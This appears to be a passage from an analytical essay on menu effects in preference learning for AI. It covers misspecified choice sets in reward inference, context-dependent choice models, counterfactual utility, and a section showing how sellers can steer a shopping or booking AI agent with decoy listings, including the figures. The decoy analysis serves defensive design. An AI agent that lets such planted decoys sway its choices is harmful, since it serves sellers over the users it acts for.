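| Model | A's share without C | A's share with C |
|---|---|---|
| Luce | 50% | 50% |
| LESS, treating C as a full copy of B | 50% | 67% |
| Partial order, with no view on A against B or C | 50% | 33% |

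The context-dependent model can produce any of these results, depending on the data, so a developer who models the set of options still has to find out how it affects annotators' judgments.

In 2025, Procaccia and colleagues proposed weights for language-model training that discount similar responses, much as LESS discounted similar paths. Like LESS, these weights depend on how one measures similarity.

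In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person was choosing from. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger pack beside it. A robot that assumes the person saw both packs will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

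The researchers simulated such mistakes on small maps where a robot had to reach a goal, worth 2 points, and avoid lava. They measured how many fewer points the robot earned than one that knew the person's real options.

| Did the person have the best option? | Robot's list of the person's options | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too short | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too long | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, some extra | −0.001 |
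| No | Too long | 0.23 |
| No | Some missing, some extra | 2.06 |

The first two rows cancel exactly. If the person would choose the same option from either list, swapping the real list with the assumed one turns a loss into an equal gain.

The median loss was zero in every row, so a few large losses account for the 2.06. They happen when the person's choice is the worst option on the robot's list. For instance, someone who has only two bad paths takes the one with slightly less lava. If every other path on the robot's list is shorter and has less lava than the chosen one, the robot infers that the person prefers long paths with more lava.

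Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a list of options that is too long rather than too short. That is reasonable when the person probably had the best option available. The peanut shopper didn't, and the robot's list was already too long in that case.

Since then, language-model developers have relied mainly on explicit comparisons, which record the responses that each annotator saw. This removes the simplest form of the problem, but an annotator who skims the second of two long answers is still in the same position as the shopper. Feedback from ordinary use is even harder to interpret, because someone who clicks "thumbs up" may be comparing the answer with another chatbot's or with a web search, or may not be comparing it with anything.

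### Which menu applies after training?

Suppose X, Y and Z are three possible replies to a prompt, and a developer has learned the effects in the table for them. The chatbot should write Y if the menu is X and Y, but X if the menu also includes Z. The user will see only one reply, so there is no actual menu to determine which one the chatbot should write.

Choices alone can't determine the basic scores, so we can't simply use those scores and ignore the adjustments. If we raise X's basic score by 1 and also raise every other option's adjustment for X by 1, all the scores on any menu that contains X go up by 1 and nothing changes on menus without X, so every prediction stays the same. To settle on one set of basic scores, Seshadri and colleagues require each option's effects on the others to average zero over the full list of options. The basic scores therefore depend on what is in that list,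 and lengthening it can change their order.

The developer could instead assume that the menu is the training pool, but the result would then depend again on which drafts the system sampled.

A fixed reference set would at least give a stable order. But as Peitler and Schlag warned, whoever picks the set can pick the result. Publishing the set before training would make this harder, though someone would still have to defend its contents.

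There is a better case for considering what the user could get elsewhere. A rough explanation of tenancy law is worth more to someone who can't afford a lawyer than to someone who is seeing one tomorrow. But the chatbot often doesn't know which user it has. When it does, that fact belongs in the prompt, like the list of free meeting rooms. If rival products counted as options, one company could also change another's chatbot by releasing or withdrawing a model.

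Some products do present several options at once. A context-dependent model suits a tool that suggests three replies to a customer service agent, because the tool needs to predict how the suggestions will affect one another.

### Steering a chooser with decoys

AI agents that shop or book travel also choose from real menus, often written by sellers. Suppose an assistant has learned people's susceptibility to decoys along with their tastes. It gives hotel A a score of 0.41 and hotel B a score of 0, so it books A 60 percent of the time. B's owner then lists a worse room at the same price. This decoy scores −3 and raises B's score by 0.8.

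| Decoys listed | Books A | Books B | Books a decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 1 | 40% | 59% | 1% |
| 5 | 3% | 97% | under 1% |

The owner hasn't improved hotel B or lowered its price. The effect grows so fast because the model adds up the decoys' effects without limit, and people are unlikely to respond that way. An assistant that used Luce's formula with the original scores would still prefer A to B by three to two, however many decoys the owner listed.

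The assistant could first delete any room that is worse than another in every respect. That stops the crudest decoys, but a decoy would pass this filter if the owner made it a cent cheaper than the room it is meant to promote. A safer design uses the menu to interpret the human choices in the training data, then prevents the mere presence of a listing from changing the scores of the others. If some of the menu's effects on scores are worth keeping, this design loses them too.

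### What would have happened otherwise

Rejected options can matter because of what they would have led to. Many people think it is worse for a doctor to kill a patient with an experimental drug than to let a patient die when the drug would have saved them. Applying this view requires considering what would have happened under the other treatment. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) studies preferences of this kind, which rank each outcome together with the outcomes the other options would have produced.

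Koch and colleagues give an example about bail. Suppose 83 percent of defendants would avoid rearrest if released and 86 percent would if a judge imposed cash bail. If the two outcomes are independent for each defendant, bail prevents a rearrest for 14 percent of defendants and causes one for 12 percent. A judge who considers causing a rearrest twice as bad as failing to prevent one would choose release. Other researchers had used the same formula and probabilities to make such preferences look absurd. In their version, someone playing Russian roulette who follows the formula would choose a one in six chance of death over a one in seven chance. Koch and colleagues conclude that the formula suits some decisions and not others.

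They also prove that these preferences can satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, including transitivity, if the unchosen outcomes count as part of what the person is ranking. This answers the charge of incoherence, but much as redescription did for the pie eater, by making the options more detailed. It doesn't protect anyone from being steered. Take three gambles, each with three equally likely prizes:

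- Gamble 1 pays 2, 4 or 9.
- Gamble 2 pays 1, 6 or 8.
- Gamble 3 pays 3, 5 or 7.

All three gambles pay 5 on average. Someone who prefers whichever gamble is more likely to pay more will choose 1 over 2, 2 over 3, and 3 over 1, since the chosen gamble in each pair has a five in nine chance of paying more. Whoever decides which two gambles to offer can therefore get any of the three chosen. If the person considers each offer separately, a trader could also charge them a small fee for every swap and lead them back to their original gamble.

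Koch and colleagues describe the same trade-off that Peitler and Schlag found for groups, between evaluating options against the current menu and against a fixed set. If each evaluation considers just the current pair, transitivity is guaranteed only when the unchosen outcome affects both options' values equally and so doesn't influence the choice. Evaluating everything against one fixed set always gives a transitive order, but the order depends on the set. In one of their examples, option *a* is worth more when a third option is more likely to fail, while option *b* is worth 0.5 in both cases considered. If the third option fails three times in four, *a* is worth 0.75 and ranks above *b*. If the third option fails one time in four, *a* is worth 0.25 and ranks below *b*.

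There is also a practical obstacle, because a developer can measure how users fare on average after each of two answers but never sees how the same user would have fared after the other one. The bail calculation relied on an assumption of independence to get around this. Without such an assumption, data can determine a formula's value only if the formula adds up a separate term for each possible outcome. With just two options, those formulas lead to the same choices as ordinary preferences over outcomes.

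A chatbot's answer should be compared with what would happen to the user without it, which has little to do with the drafts an annotator saw. Sometimes, though, a draft contains a fact the annotators were missing. In the ibuprofen example, the warning in answer C moved annotators from A (go ahead) to B (ask a pharmacist). A context-dependent model would record this as a positive effect of C on B. If the developer removed that effect before release, the chatbot would go back to writing A, which the better-informed annotators had rejected. The model can't distinguish this case from a decoy, because B gains when C appears in both cases, so the developer has to read C to tell which it is.
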